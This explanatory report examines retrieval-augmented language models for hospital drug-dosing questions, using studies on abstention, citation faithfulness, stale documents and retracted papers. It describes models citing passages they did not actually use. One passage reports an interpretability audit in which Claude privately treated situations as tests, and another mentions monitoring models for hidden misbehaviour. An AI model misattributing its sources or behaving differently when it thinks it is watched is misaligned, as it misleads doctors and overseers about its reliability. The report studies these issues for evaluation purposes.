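In the first two cases, 14.5% of all questions, the model lacks the evidence and can still decline. Suppose one system then answers from memory 20% of the time and another 98% of the time, and that memory is right half the time. Out of 100 questions:

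| System | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually declines without evidence | 82.7 | 5.7 | 11.6 |
| Almost always answers | 88.3 | 11.4 | 0.3 |

The system that almost always answers is more accurate overall than the cautious one, but it gives twice as many wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, as in the 90% confidence rule, the cautious system scores about 31 and the other about −14. Improving the search would help both, but the system that almost always answers would gain more from a change in what it does without evidence. No policy on declining removes the last 4.3%, because in those cases the model has the right passage and no obvious reason to decline.

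The rates in this example are invented, so a hospital needs to measure its own. It can take a few hundred real questions and have a pharmacist check whether the formulary contains the answer to each one. Where it does, the pharmacist then checks whether the search returned the necessary passage. Finally, the hospital can give the model the correct passage by hand and count the model's errors. The order matters because replacing the model won't help if the formulary has no entry.

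### Questions the corpus cannot answer

Do Rosario and colleagues tested how real products respond when the documents they search don't contain the answer. They tested OpenAI's product, which ran on GPT-5.4, Google's, on Gemini 3 Flash, and CustomGPT.ai's own, on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Because of how they had built the corpus, 18 pages accidentally lacked the expected answer, but they kept those pages in the test. No other document contained the answers to those 18 questions either, so any answer had to come from the model's memory. They asked each question three times, which makes 54 attempts per product.

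| Product | Answered without evidence, of 54 | Of those, wrong | Correct on all 1,000 questions | Declined on all 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 (22.2%) | 6 | 94.8% | 3.3% |
| Google | 53 (98.1%) | 20 | 96.8% | 0.2% |
| CustomGPT.ai | 9 (16.7%) | 3 | 86.6% | 11.1% |

Google's product had the highest accuracy and answered nearly every question that it should have declined. It answered correctly from memory in 33 of the 53 cases, and an ordinary accuracy test would have counted those as successes. But the questions were about public facts. The model's memory would be of little use for questions about a hospital's own protocols. The researchers expect the same behavior to produce many more false answers there, but they did not test this.

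Google's product also answered even though the researchers had told it to rely on the documents and had given it a sentence for declining. OpenAI's product received the same instruction. CustomGPT.ai's product could not take this instruction, yet it declined most often. The researchers had also written a stricter instruction but didn't use it, so a hospital might get better behavior from Google's product by trying a stricter instruction. Fasolino's small model always abstained under such an instruction, which suggests that this is worth testing.

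Caution also has a drawback, because a doctor who gets a needless refusal has to look up the fact in the label. About 10% of the answers from CustomGPT.ai's product were refusals of questions that the corpus could answer, usually because its search had returned nothing. The two cautious products can't be ranked on the unanswerable questions, because a difference of 3 attempts in 54 is equivalent to one question in 18. The gap between them and Google's product is much too large to be chance.

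CustomGPT.ai tested its own product against its competitors' products, a conflict of interest that the researchers disclose. They hid the products' names from the graders, used grading models from three companies and published their logs. Their product doesn't come first overall, but one scoring choice did favor it. When a wrong answer loses 9 points, CustomGPT.ai's product beats Google's by 64.5 points to 58.8 per 100 questions. The researchers also subtract 9 points for a correct answer to a question that the corpus can't answer. Without that rule, Google's product would lead by about 70 to 66.5.

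The rule makes sense for a hospital that wants every dose to come from its formulary, because a correct dose from memory still gives the doctor no source to check. It makes less sense for a buyer who cares only about accuracy. Either buyer can easily run the test by removing the ramipril entry from a copy of the corpus, asking for the dose and seeing whether the system declines. Repeating this with a hundred entries would give a better estimate than 18 questions.

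### When to look something up

A designer also has to decide when the system searches. It can search for every question, search only when the model seems unsure, or search to check each claim after the model writes a draft.

| When the system searches | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| For every question | A few seconds and a few cents per answer | The model answers from passages that don't settle the question |
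| When the model is unsure | Low, since many questions need no search | The model is confident and wrong, so no search takes place |
| After drafting, for each claim | Highest, since one answer can contain a dozen claims | The check passes a false claim or misses an omission |

Searching every time is the easiest design to audit, because every answer can be compared with retrieved text. In Do Rosario and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 took a median of 3.0 seconds and $0.0006 per answer from memory, and 9.2 seconds and $0.047 with OpenAI's document search. That almost eightyfold increase in cost may be too much for a free chatbot with millions of users, but the added cost is negligible when the answer informs a prescription.

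Searching only when the model's confidence is low saves most of that money. Self-RAG, a research system from 2023, uses a model trained to write special markers that show when to fetch passages and whether those passages support the text. Chatbots that choose when to search the web use the same idea. This approach is safe only if the model's confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong.

The FACTS results suggest that models often give a wrong answer instead of declining. On the recall questions, Gemini 3 Pro declined 1.4% and got 22% wrong. A system that searched only when this model would otherwise decline would almost never search, and it would let through 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. With GPT-5 mini, the system would search for 68% of the questions and still let through 16 wrong answers per 100. Declining is a crude sign of uncertainty, and a confidence score might work better,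 but it would need the same testing.

In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models about artworks and papers, some invented by the researchers and others real but obscure. The models often abstained on the invented items but tended to guess on the obscure ones. The researchers think that a real but obscure item leaves some trace in the training text, enough to prompt a guess. A model may therefore answer a question about a rare fact, such as the ramipril question, without searching.

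Checking after drafting can catch errors that the other two designs miss, including details that the model added to a correct passage. Fan and colleagues' grader, which works much like such a checker, could run up to five rounds of searches for each claim. For ten answers containing about 120 claims, the searches cost about 11 cents in total, and running the grading model cost extra. A simpler checker that read only the short extracts in the search results agreed with the students less often on whether a source supported a claim, 81.8% of the time against 87.9%.

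Suppose that 30 of 100 claims are unsupported, and that a checker correctly classifies 88% of the supported claims and 88% of the unsupported ones. It catches about 26 of the 30 unsupported claims and misses about 4. It also wrongly flags about 8 of the 70 supported claims. Of the claims that pass, about 5.5% are unsupported, down from 30%. However, about a quarter of the warnings are false, and doctors who see many false warnings may start to ignore them.

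A checker can also go wrong by searching for pages that agree with the draft, since many false claims have support somewhere on the web. It can only check what the draft contains. If the draft gives the usual adult dose of ramipril without mentioning kidney function, each claim may be true and well supported, but the dose may still be too high for a patient with impaired kidneys.

Designers can combine these approaches. When a doctor asks about a dose, a hospital can have the system search the formulary every time, decline to answer if the passages don't contain the dose limit, and check the stated dose against the passage before the doctor sees it. This restricts the resource-intensive check to the one or two claims that could injure the patient. If a doctor asks what GFR stands for, the hospital can let the model decide whether to search.

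## Checking that a citation is sound

Comparing a stated dose with the cited passage catches many errors, but a citation can be unsound in other ways. A sound citation must meet four conditions.

| Requirement | A failure in the ramipril case | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | The answer cites a label section that doesn't exist | Software looks up the reference |
| It is the right kind of source | The answer cites a forum post | The hospital decides in advance which documents count |
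| It supports the claim | The cited label gives a different limit | A person or a second model compares the claim with the passage |
| The claim came from it | The model recalled the limit and then found a passage that agreed | A tester changes the passage and asks again |

Support and provenance are easy to confuse. A passage supports a claim if it says the same thing. A claim's provenance is where it came from, which can be the cited passage or the model's memory.

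### Existence, kind and support

A program can check that a cited passage exists without using a language model. In a curated corpus every passage has an identifier, and the program can reject any citation whose identifier doesn't match a retrieved passage. Early chatbots had no such check, and *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites studies from 2023 and 2024 that found hallucination rates of 86% and 91% for references the chatbots wrote from memory. Newer models invent far fewer references, as Fan and colleagues' results showed, but still invent some.

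People should decide which documents count as authorities. *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (Shanivendra, 2026) describes a system for tax questions that searches only documents from the US Internal Revenue Service and the tax authorities of California and New York. The test corpus had 298 documents, split into 10,491 passages. Each passage keeps its document identifier and page range, so an analyst can find it in the original document. Shanivendra kept model-written summaries out of the corpus because a summary can drop a condition, and a citation to it would lead the analyst to a model's wording instead of the official text.

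An official document can still be the wrong one to cite. For example, the official label for a tablet that combines ramipril with another drug may set different limits from the label for ramipril alone. An approved list therefore narrows the choice of sources but doesn't ensure that the right one is cited.

Checking support is harder to automate because someone or something has to read the passage. The checker also has to identify which claims matter. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about how long a character in a novel was in a coma. The model attached five references to the words "novel" and "the choice" (the book's title), but none to "three months", the only fact the reader had asked for.

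A checker that scored only those five references would have missed the gap. For a dosing system, the checker should start from the dose and look for a citation for that number.

### Support without provenance

Suppose the search returns a passage from the current ramipril label that limits the dose to 5 mg a day in severe kidney impairment. The model learned the same figure in training, writes "5 mg" from memory, and cites the label because the figures match. The label exists, is the right kind of source and supports the claim, but the model did not take the claim from it. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. They count a citation as faithful only if the passage supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it.

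This answer is correct, and a doctor who opens the label will find the limit there. But the same behavior can give a wrong answer an equally convincing citation. If the search also returns a general page that gives 10 mg as the adult maximum, a model that recalls 10 mg can cite that page. Whichever figure the model recalls, it finds a passage that agrees, so the agreement is not independent evidence that the figure is right. If the model recalls the right figure 70% of the time, its cited answers will also be right 70% of the time.

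Agreement between an answer and a passage carries some information when wrong answers are hard to match. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, finds a matching passage for 95% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones, and declines to answer when it finds no match. It then gives an average of 66.5 correct answers and 6 wrong ones, so its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 70% to about 92%. But that improvement depends on what the corpus contains, so a hospital can't count on it without measuring it.

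Where an answer comes from also determines whether correcting the source corrects the answer. If the hospital lowers the limit in its formulary from 5 mg to 2.5 mg, an answer drawn from the passage changes too, but a recalled answer stays at 5 mg and may cite the corrected page.

Some systems write the answer first and search for citations afterwards. Wallat and colleagues point out that such citations can never show how the model reached its answer. Checking after drafting is still useful because the citations can show that a source supports the answer, but a buyer should ask whether a product retrieves sources before or after it writes.

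### Changing a value and asking again

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often cited answers come from memory. Their experiment has four steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
2. Software finds a number, often a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages but not in the question.
3. The software replaces that number throughout the passages, including their titles, with a false one. By default, a false year is 18 to 40 years off.
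4. The model answers the same question from the edited passages.

If the model gives the false value that was put into the passages, its answer came from them. If it gives the original value, which no passage still contains, the answer came from memory. In one case, the edited passages dated the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, but the model wrote 1977 and cited three of them. When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, the same model answered 1967, which is false but matches the passages.

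The researchers tested six open models (five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model) on 800 questions each. The number in each model's name is its count of parameters, or weights, in billions.

| Model | Claims from memory | Of those, with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% (6 of 498) | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% (27 of 417) | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% (38 of 456) | 36 of 38 (95%) |
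| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% (35 of 426) | 35 of 35 (100%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% (56 of 420) | 50 of 56 (89%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% (70 of 446) | 66 of 70 (94%) |

In the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, claims from memory carried citations about as often as claims from the passages. A doctor can therefore learn almost nothing about where a claim came from by seeing that it has a citation.

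The rate rose with size in the Qwen family, although the evidence comes mainly from the smallest and largest models. Llama-3.1-8B had nearly twice the rate of the similarly sized Qwen model, so size is not the only factor. What a model has memorized also matters. For values that Qwen2.5-7B could produce without any passages, 13.2% of claims came from memory, compared with 2.9% for the other values. A model is therefore probably more likely to give the ordinary adult dose of ramipril from memory than the rarer limit for patients with failing kidneys.

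### How far to trust the rates

The rates were higher when the planted value was further from the true one. When the planted year was off by two to five years, the rate was 4.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.5% for Qwen2.5-14B. When it was off by 120 to 200 years, the rates were 16.3% and 17.6%. Rejecting an absurd date is sensible, so the small changes give the fairest estimate.

In about a quarter of its cases, Qwen2.5-14B reported the planted value but also gave the value it had memorized and added a warning that the source looked wrong. Abbas and colleagues hadn't planned for this response and count it as an answer from the passages. The response may be the best one for a hospital, because the doctor sees the formulary's figure and learns that something conflicts with it.

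An early version of the experiment changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a model could read the true year in a heading. Correcting this lowered Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 18.7% to 8.2%. Three outside annotators later judged 120 of Qwen2.5-14B's answers. When at least two of them agreed, their verdict matched the automatic label 83% of the time.

The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for leading commercial models. The method also covers only claims with a number to replace. About 70% of answers in the main question set had such a number, compared with about 20% in two other sets. The tests included no drug doses.

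A hospital can run the experiment on its own system, even with a commercial model, because it only has to change the passages. A pharmacist makes a test copy of the formulary, which must never reach doctors, and changes the ramipril limit in every table and heading from 5 mg to a plausible false value such as 7.5 mg. The pharmacist then asks the system for the maximum dose. If the answer is still 5 mg, it came from memory. If none of 100 altered entries produces the old value, the hospital can be fairly confident that the system answers from memory less than about 3% of the time on questions of that kind.

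### Why support checks miss recalled claims

Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect recalled claims with a standard support checker, a small model that estimates whether one text follows from another. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random recalled claim as more suspicious than a random claim from the passages. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The checker scored between 0.45 and 0.55 on the six models, which is no better than guessing. Three other checkers did no better.

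The researchers' explanation is that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That explains ordinary use well but doesn't fully explain this test, because the editing had removed the original value from every passage. None of Qwen2.5-7B's 35 recalled claims cited a passage that contained the stated value, yet the checker missed the plain contradiction between the two numbers and gave those claims higher average support than the others.

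A better checker, or a program that compares the numbers, could catch the contradictions in the edited passages. But with unedited passages, even a perfect support checker would approve a recalled claim if the label happens to confirm it.

### Moving a citation with a few words

Wallat and colleagues ran a different experiment to test how models choose citations. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. After the model answered a question, they copied a short phrase from its answer into another passage and asked again. A phrase such as "Emperor penguin" is not evidence by itself, so if the model cited the altered passage, it was probably matching words.

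Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when it was a random passage, 57% when it was a relevant passage that the model had not cited before, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. The 55% is hard to interpret because the model might have cited those passages again anyway.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* repeated the test with a control for this problem, on the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited the article about Ledger. The researchers then copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, although the article was still available. The citation changed in this way for 14%, 15% and 9% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions, but for only 3% on a set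 that used web pages.

The result may not show a fault, because once the cartoon summary contains the words, a model that cites it is arguably following the instruction to answer from the passages. The researchers did not check by hand how often this applied. Either way, a doctor could open a cited page and find the exact words of the answer, even though the answer wasn't based on that page.

The same study tested three search agents that other teams had built from Qwen2.5-7B by rewarding correct final answers. None cited measurably more faithfully, and one did slightly worse on one question set. The study was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points. Accurate answers from a vendor's system are therefore not evidence that its citations are faithful.

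These percentages can't be compared directly with those of Abbas and colleagues. Copying a phrase tests whether a citation moves to a passage that didn't supply the answer, while replacing a value tests whether the answer came from the passages at all.

### When flagging a claim pays

A system could warn the doctor whenever a cited claim seems to come from memory. Whether that helps depends on how many warnings are right and on what each kind of error costs. Let *p* be the detector's precision, the share of flagged claims that really came from memory. Let a false alarm cost 1 and a missed claim cost *c*. Each correct flag then saves *c* and each false one costs 1, so the expected gain per flag is

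p × c − (1 − p) × 1

This is above zero when

p > 1 / (1 + c)

If both errors are equally harmful, *c* is 1 and precision has to exceed 0.5. Abbas and colleagues reached a precision of at most 0.45, on Qwen2.5-14B. At that precision, 55 of every 100 flags would be wrong, so flagging would do more harm than good.

Raising the penalty for misses lowers the precision at which flagging becomes worthwhile, to 0.25 when *c* is 3 and to 0.1 when *c* is 9. At a precision of 0.45, flagging is worthwhile once the penalty for a miss is more than about 1.2 times the penalty for a false alarm. When the researchers set *c* to 3, flagging cut the total penalty by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, but by 7% or less for two other models and not at all for the remaining three.

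High precision is difficult because recalled claims are rare. Suppose a detector catches 70% of recalled claims and wrongly flags 20% of the others. If 13 claims in 100 come from memory, it flags about 9 correctly and 17 wrongly, a precision of 34%. If only 5 in 100 do, its precision falls to 16%.

A hospital also has to choose *c* carefully, because a recalled claim is often true. Suppose a wrong dose is 50 times as bad as a needless check, and one recalled dose in ten is wrong. Missing a recalled dose is then 5 times as bad as a needless check on average, so *c* is 5 and the threshold for flagging a claim is 1/6. For a claim about when ramipril went on sale, *c* might be well below 1, and the hospital shouldn't flag it.

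The most effective detectors compared the model's predictions at the disputed number with and without the passages. If the passages hardly change the prediction, the model had probably memorized the value already. These detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.79 when researchers showed them which number to check. When the detector had to find the number itself, its score on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.76 to 0.67. The comparison also measures whether the model has memorized a value, not whether it used that memory to answer. Qwen2.5-7B could have answered 220 of the claims from memory, but it followed the edited passages on 191 of them.

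### Auditing what a model memorized

The provenance that retrieval provides would matter less if facts recalled from memory could also be reliably traced to their sources. Researchers have tried three ways of tracing them, but none yet gives a doctor a citation to rely on.

The first method is to search the training text for the model's words. Liu and colleagues' tool for OLMo does this, keeping the most distinctive matches and showing up to ten documents for each. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the tool found the same words in the training data, and a user could open the original web page to judge the source. With the tool's final settings, the top document averaged 1.82 on a relevance scale from 0 to 3. A match doesn't show where the model learned the fact or whether the fact is true, and a sentence about the maximum dose of ramipril could match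 pages about patients with healthy kidneys.

Exact matching also works poorly when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on computer code with renamed variables. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, the tool scored 30 to 45 points lower than a competing method at ranking the true source near the top. A model's paraphrase of a drug label would probably be similarly hard to trace to its source.

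Another approach is to train the model to name its training documents. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) showed that this can work when the training text restates the facts in varied ways, but that study used artificial biographies. Huang and colleagues tried it on real documents, including Wikipedia articles and scientific papers. Adding each document's title to its text achieved little. On questions about scientific papers, only 2.4% of a 7-billion-parameter model's citations were correct. The researchers then generated practice questions that linked titles to facts and facts to titles, which raised the share of correct citations to between 24% and 33% on four sets of questions.

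The software let the model choose only from real titles, so every cited document existed, but at least two-thirds of the citations did not count as correct. Some of those may be acceptable, because for short answers Huang and colleagues accepted only the document each question came from. Larger models and more practice questions improved the results, so the method may get better. Even a correct title shows only that the model associates the fact with a document that contains it, and the model may have learned the fact from other documents.

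The remaining approach is to read the model's internal activity while it answers. *LatentAudit* (Yu, Xing and Han, 2026) compares that activity with a numerical representation of the retrieved evidence and flags an answer when the two are too far apart. On biomedical questions, it had an AUROC of 0.942, almost as high as the 0.948 of a GPT-4o grader, and took less than a millisecond. It did worse when the evidence was on the right topic but incomplete. The method checks whether the evidence supports the answer, not whether the model got the answer from that evidence, because a dose recalled from memory that agrees with the label would probably also look close to the evidence.

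In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) from Anthropic's interpretability team trained one model to describe another's internal activity in words and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where Claude treated a situation as a test without saying so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true explanations, so the researchers confirmed their findings by other methods.

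In December 2026 the team announced that its focus had moved away from fully explaining how models work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now favors research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models' internal activity for misbehavior. Such monitoring could help catch a model that hides what it is doing, but it would not give the doctor a document for the ramipril limit.

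### Quotations checked word for word

When the answer is a single dose limit, a hospital can use a simpler safeguard that requires the model to return the exact sentence it relies on and the passage's identifier. A program then searches the stored passage for that sentence and withholds the answer if it isn't there. The program can also check that the dose in the answer matches the dose in the quotation. In a stricter version, the model returns only a sentence number and the program copies the sentence from the document, so the model can't misquote it.

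A program that compares a quotation with its source can safely ignore line breaks and extra spaces, but not punctuation, because it would then treat 2.5 mg and 25 mg as the same dose. If a harmless difference causes the program to block a good quotation, the doctor only has to open the label.

A quotation that exactly matches the document can still mislead. For example, "Maximum 5 mg daily" may come from the row for a different level of kidney function than the patient's. Shanivendra's way of preparing tables helps because it turns each row into a sentence that repeats the column headings, so a quotation from that row would include the kidney function it applies to. The program must also show the doctor the original page, in case the conversion went wrong.

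The program can't check whether the label is current, whether another passage contains an exception, or whether the model chose the quotation to fit a figure it had recalled. It would also have accepted the Batman cartoon as a source, because the four copied words appeared in it. If the limit depends on both the patient's kidney function and another drug, the answer may need two quotations. The program can confirm that both are genuine, but a pharmacist still has to check that the model combined them correctly.

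## Keeping facts current

A quotation can match a hospital's stored copy of a drug label word for word and still give last year's dose limit. Stale facts, which were once correct but no longer are, persist in a model's weights for different reasons than in a retrieval corpus.

### How weights and documents go stale

A model can't recall a dose limit set after its training cutoff. It may also miss a change made shortly before the cutoff, because the training text can contain years of pages with the old limit and only a few pages with the new one.

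Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, checked how often official corrections reach training text. Of 2,082 errors that the European Union had corrected in its laws, 95.5% remained in a public dataset for training legal models. In one French text, the minimum time for keeping certain records was one year, although the corrected version sets two. In a sample of general web text, Gracia found that websites were still copying 60 passages from Internet standards with a known error. The corrected wording appeared on later pages for only 2 of the 60.

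Gracia then asked five models 59 questions about serious corrections to EU law, without giving them any documents. Most answers gave neither the corrected nor the uncorrected wording. Of those that gave one or the other, 45% gave the uncorrected wording. Only one of the 295 answers was an admission of not knowing. The study doesn't prove that the training text caused the uncorrected answers. A model trained on the legal dataset favored the uncorrected wording no more than the model it was built from.

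A corpus goes stale when someone adds the new ramipril label and leaves the old one in place. The two labels share nearly all their wording, so neither a keyword search nor a search by meaning can reliably tell which is current. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested keyword search on a collection of current and earlier versions of Wikipedia articles. The top five results included a current document for 87% of questions and an outdated one for 88%. Two embedding models, which search by meaning, also put an outdated passage in the top five for more than half of the questions. Two editions of a drug label are probably as hard to tell apart as these Wikipedia versions, though outdated pages on the open web usually differ more from their replacements.

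### Retraining, editing and replacing

To retrain a model, its developer collects newer text, trains the model on it, tests the result and releases it. A hospital that uses a commercial model has to wait for the developer to do this. The hospital then still has to test whether the model's answer has changed, because retraining usually adds the new drug label to the training text without removing every copy of the old dose limit.

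Fact editing changes selected weights so that a prompt about the ramipril limit produces 2.5 mg instead of 5 mg. It needs far less computation than retraining, but the hospital must have access to the weights. The hospital also has to check how the edit changes other facts, which researchers call ripple effects. Facts that depend on the edited one should change with it, while unrelated facts should stay the same.

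*SUIT* (2025) compares three editing methods on 100 single edits to facts about well-known subjects. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after the edit.

| Test after the edit | AlphaEdit | SUIT | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same fact, using another name for the subject | 100 | 100 | 13 |
| Facts that follow logically from the new one | 21 | 26 | 19 |
| Two-step questions that use the new fact, first type | 48 | 50 | 26 |
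| Two-step questions that use the new fact, second type | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Facts that the edit should not affect | 60 | 50 | 22 |

An edited model could therefore give the new ramipril limit under the drug's brand name and still approve a prescription for 5 mg. *ChainEdit* (2025) describes updating logically implied facts as the hardest part of the task. Some of the errors in the last row may involve facts the model never knew, but the gap between 22% and 60% suggests that MEMIT damaged other knowledge. None of these methods looks safe enough for dose limits.

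To replace a label, the hospital deletes the old label's passages from the search index, splits the new one into passages and embeds them, and asks a test question to see which passage comes back. Lewis and colleagues' system largely stopped naming the 2016 officeholders once it searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

| Repair | Time | Cost | Proof that the change took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Usually months, on the developer's schedule | Very high | Test questions only |
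| Editing the weights | Short, but testing takes longer than the edit | Low per edit, plus the testing | Test questions, including related and unrelated facts |
| Replacing a document | Minutes | Very low | A search of the corpus for the old text, plus test questions |

Only the last repair lets the hospital confirm that the old statement is gone from where it was stored. The hospital still needs the test questions, because the model may keep giving the old limit from memory, as some of Abbas and colleagues' models did when given edited passages.

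### When memory and a document disagree

Early experiments reached opposite conclusions about whether models follow their memory or a passage that contradicts it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two of them. In a 2021 study, models kept to their memory 47% of the time when researchers swapped a name in the passage. In a 2024 study, models followed fluently written counterevidence 96% of the time. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. *Task Matters* (2025) also found that models rely more on memory when a passage is less plausible. A model may therefore be most likely to reject a correct new label when the change is surprising, such as a tenfold cut in a dose.

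The opposite problem is that a plausible but wrong document can override a model's correct answer. ClashEval, a 2024 test, was one of several early studies to show this. More capable models have the same weakness. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a test in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions it should have answered from memory fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when a plausible passage contradicted the answer.

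A genuine document can be wrong because it is out of date. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 facts in medicine, law, software and platform policy that had been reversed, such as the routine use of beta-blockers after certain heart attacks. For each fact, they wrote a current document and an outdated one, based on official sources with dates. They counted a failure only when a model answered correctly without documents but incorrectly after reading the outdated one.

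Four open models followed the current documents in 97–100% of trials. But an outdated document with a neutral heading also overturned 30% of a small Llama model's correct medical answers and 37% of a small Qwen model's. Instructing the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they had memorized raised these rates to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5 answered nearly all the medical questions correctly on its own, but a single outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct answers.

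Having the current document in the input as well doesn't fully solve the problem. Ouyang and colleagues gave three models a current passage and two irrelevant ones, then added one outdated passage.

| Model | Correct, without outdated passage (%) | Correct, with it (%) | Wrong, without it (%) | Wrong, with it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0 | 80.8 | 4.3 | 14.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4 | 68.5 | 4.9 | 19.4 |
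| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.2 | 53.7 | 4.1 | 19.9 |

The prompt included today's date and each passage's date, and instructed the models to prefer the newest information. Putting the newest passage first raised the larger Llama model's accuracy to 88.0% but lowered Qwen's to 40.8%, so a hospital has to test the order on its own model. These models are old and fairly small, and newer ones may do better.

The results complicate the earlier advice to make a model answer only from the passages. That instruction keeps recalled doses out of the answer, but it also makes the model more likely to repeat a superseded label. Whether it helps depends on how current the corpus is. Let *d* be the probability that the retrieved document is current and *m* the probability that the model's memory is. If each gives either the old limit or the new one, and their errors are independent, the probability that the document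 is right when the two disagree is

d(1 − m) / [d(1 − m) + m(1 − d)]

The document is right in more than half of conflicts whenever *d* is greater than *m*. If memory is current for 70% of the limits (*m* = 0.7) and the retrieved document for 98% (*d* = 0.98), the document is right in about 95% of conflicts, and the strict instruction makes sense. If careless maintenance lowers *d* to 60%, the document is right in only 39%. Memory and document then also agree on the old limit for 12% of questions (0.3 × 0.4), and comparing them would not reveal the error. The true share is probably higher, because a recent change is likely to be missing from both.

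### Dates and explicit limits on validity

Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether models can use dates to tell that a document no longer applies. For each of 50 reversals with a known changeover date, they showed four models the old document twice, once with a question date before the changeover and once with a date after it. Changing the date alone had little effect on the answers. When the prompt also stated when the old advice stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. The largest Llama model switched in 47 cases when a sentence gave this date and in all 50 when a small table did. The smaller models improved less.

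Gracia found the same pattern. When five models saw the original and corrected versions of a law side by side without labels, they chose the corrected one 53% of the time, which is about chance. When each version was dated and labeled as the original or the correction, the four larger models chose correctly 99–100% of the time. Both tests offered only two answers and made the rule easy to apply, so a working system will probably do somewhat worse. Still, a label that reads "replaced on June 1, 2026" is likely to help a model much more than a publication date.

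### Answers that rely on retracted papers

When a journal retracts a paper, it withdraws its endorsement of the findings, but copies of the paper remain. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers, and that for 79% of them, nothing in the collection mentions the retraction.

Models are poor at recalling which papers have been retracted. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models without web access about 161 high-profile retracted papers. In 82% to 88% of cases, they answered that the paper had not been retracted. They also wrongly described at most 55 of 34,070 sound papers as retracted, so they were nearly always answering "no".

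Search tools don't reliably fix this. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested the free versions of nine tools in mid-2025 on 15 retracted papers, including the ten most cited (*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, 2026). They asked each tool to give an overview of the topic, list relevant articles, summarize the paper, and say whether it had been retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five parts correctly for 8 of the 15 papers. Three tools sold for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did not get all five right for any paper. SciSpace's topic overviews included the retracted paper without a warning in 8 of 15 cases, compared with 2 for Microsoft Copilot.

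The sample is small, and the graders marked "controversial" as wrong because it doesn't tell the reader that a paper was retracted. The researchers suggest that some research tools rely on databases that are rarely synchronized with retraction records. Tay found in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?* that some academic search tools did flag a retracted paper, so the failure is avoidable. Tay also points to PDFs that users upload themselves. For example, a hospital's copy of a paper saved before its retraction carries no warning.

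A chatbot can use few retracted papers without being good at checking for retractions. *AI misuse of retracted literature* tested three chatbots on 93 questions based on retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT used retracted papers in 74 answers, Grok 3 in 53 and DeepSeek in one. But ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the paper behind a question, so DeepSeek may have failed to find the papers.

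Retractions are easier to handle than most stale facts because public databases list them. OpenAlex, a free index of research, correctly flagged 392 of the 397 retracted papers that Gracia looked up. A program can check every cited paper against such a list before the doctor sees the answer, without relying on the model's judgment.

### Chatbots and voting rules

Voting rules, like dose limits, are exact and change without much publicity. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports a test of seven AI services, commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good and conducted before the US midterm elections. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have caused a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. About a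 third of Claude's answers on voting contained such errors, as did a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

The 13.9% combines stale facts with other errors, so it doesn't show how often facts were out of date. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports that part of the test used Claude's developer interface, where, according to Anthropic, some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit told NPR that it got comparable results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

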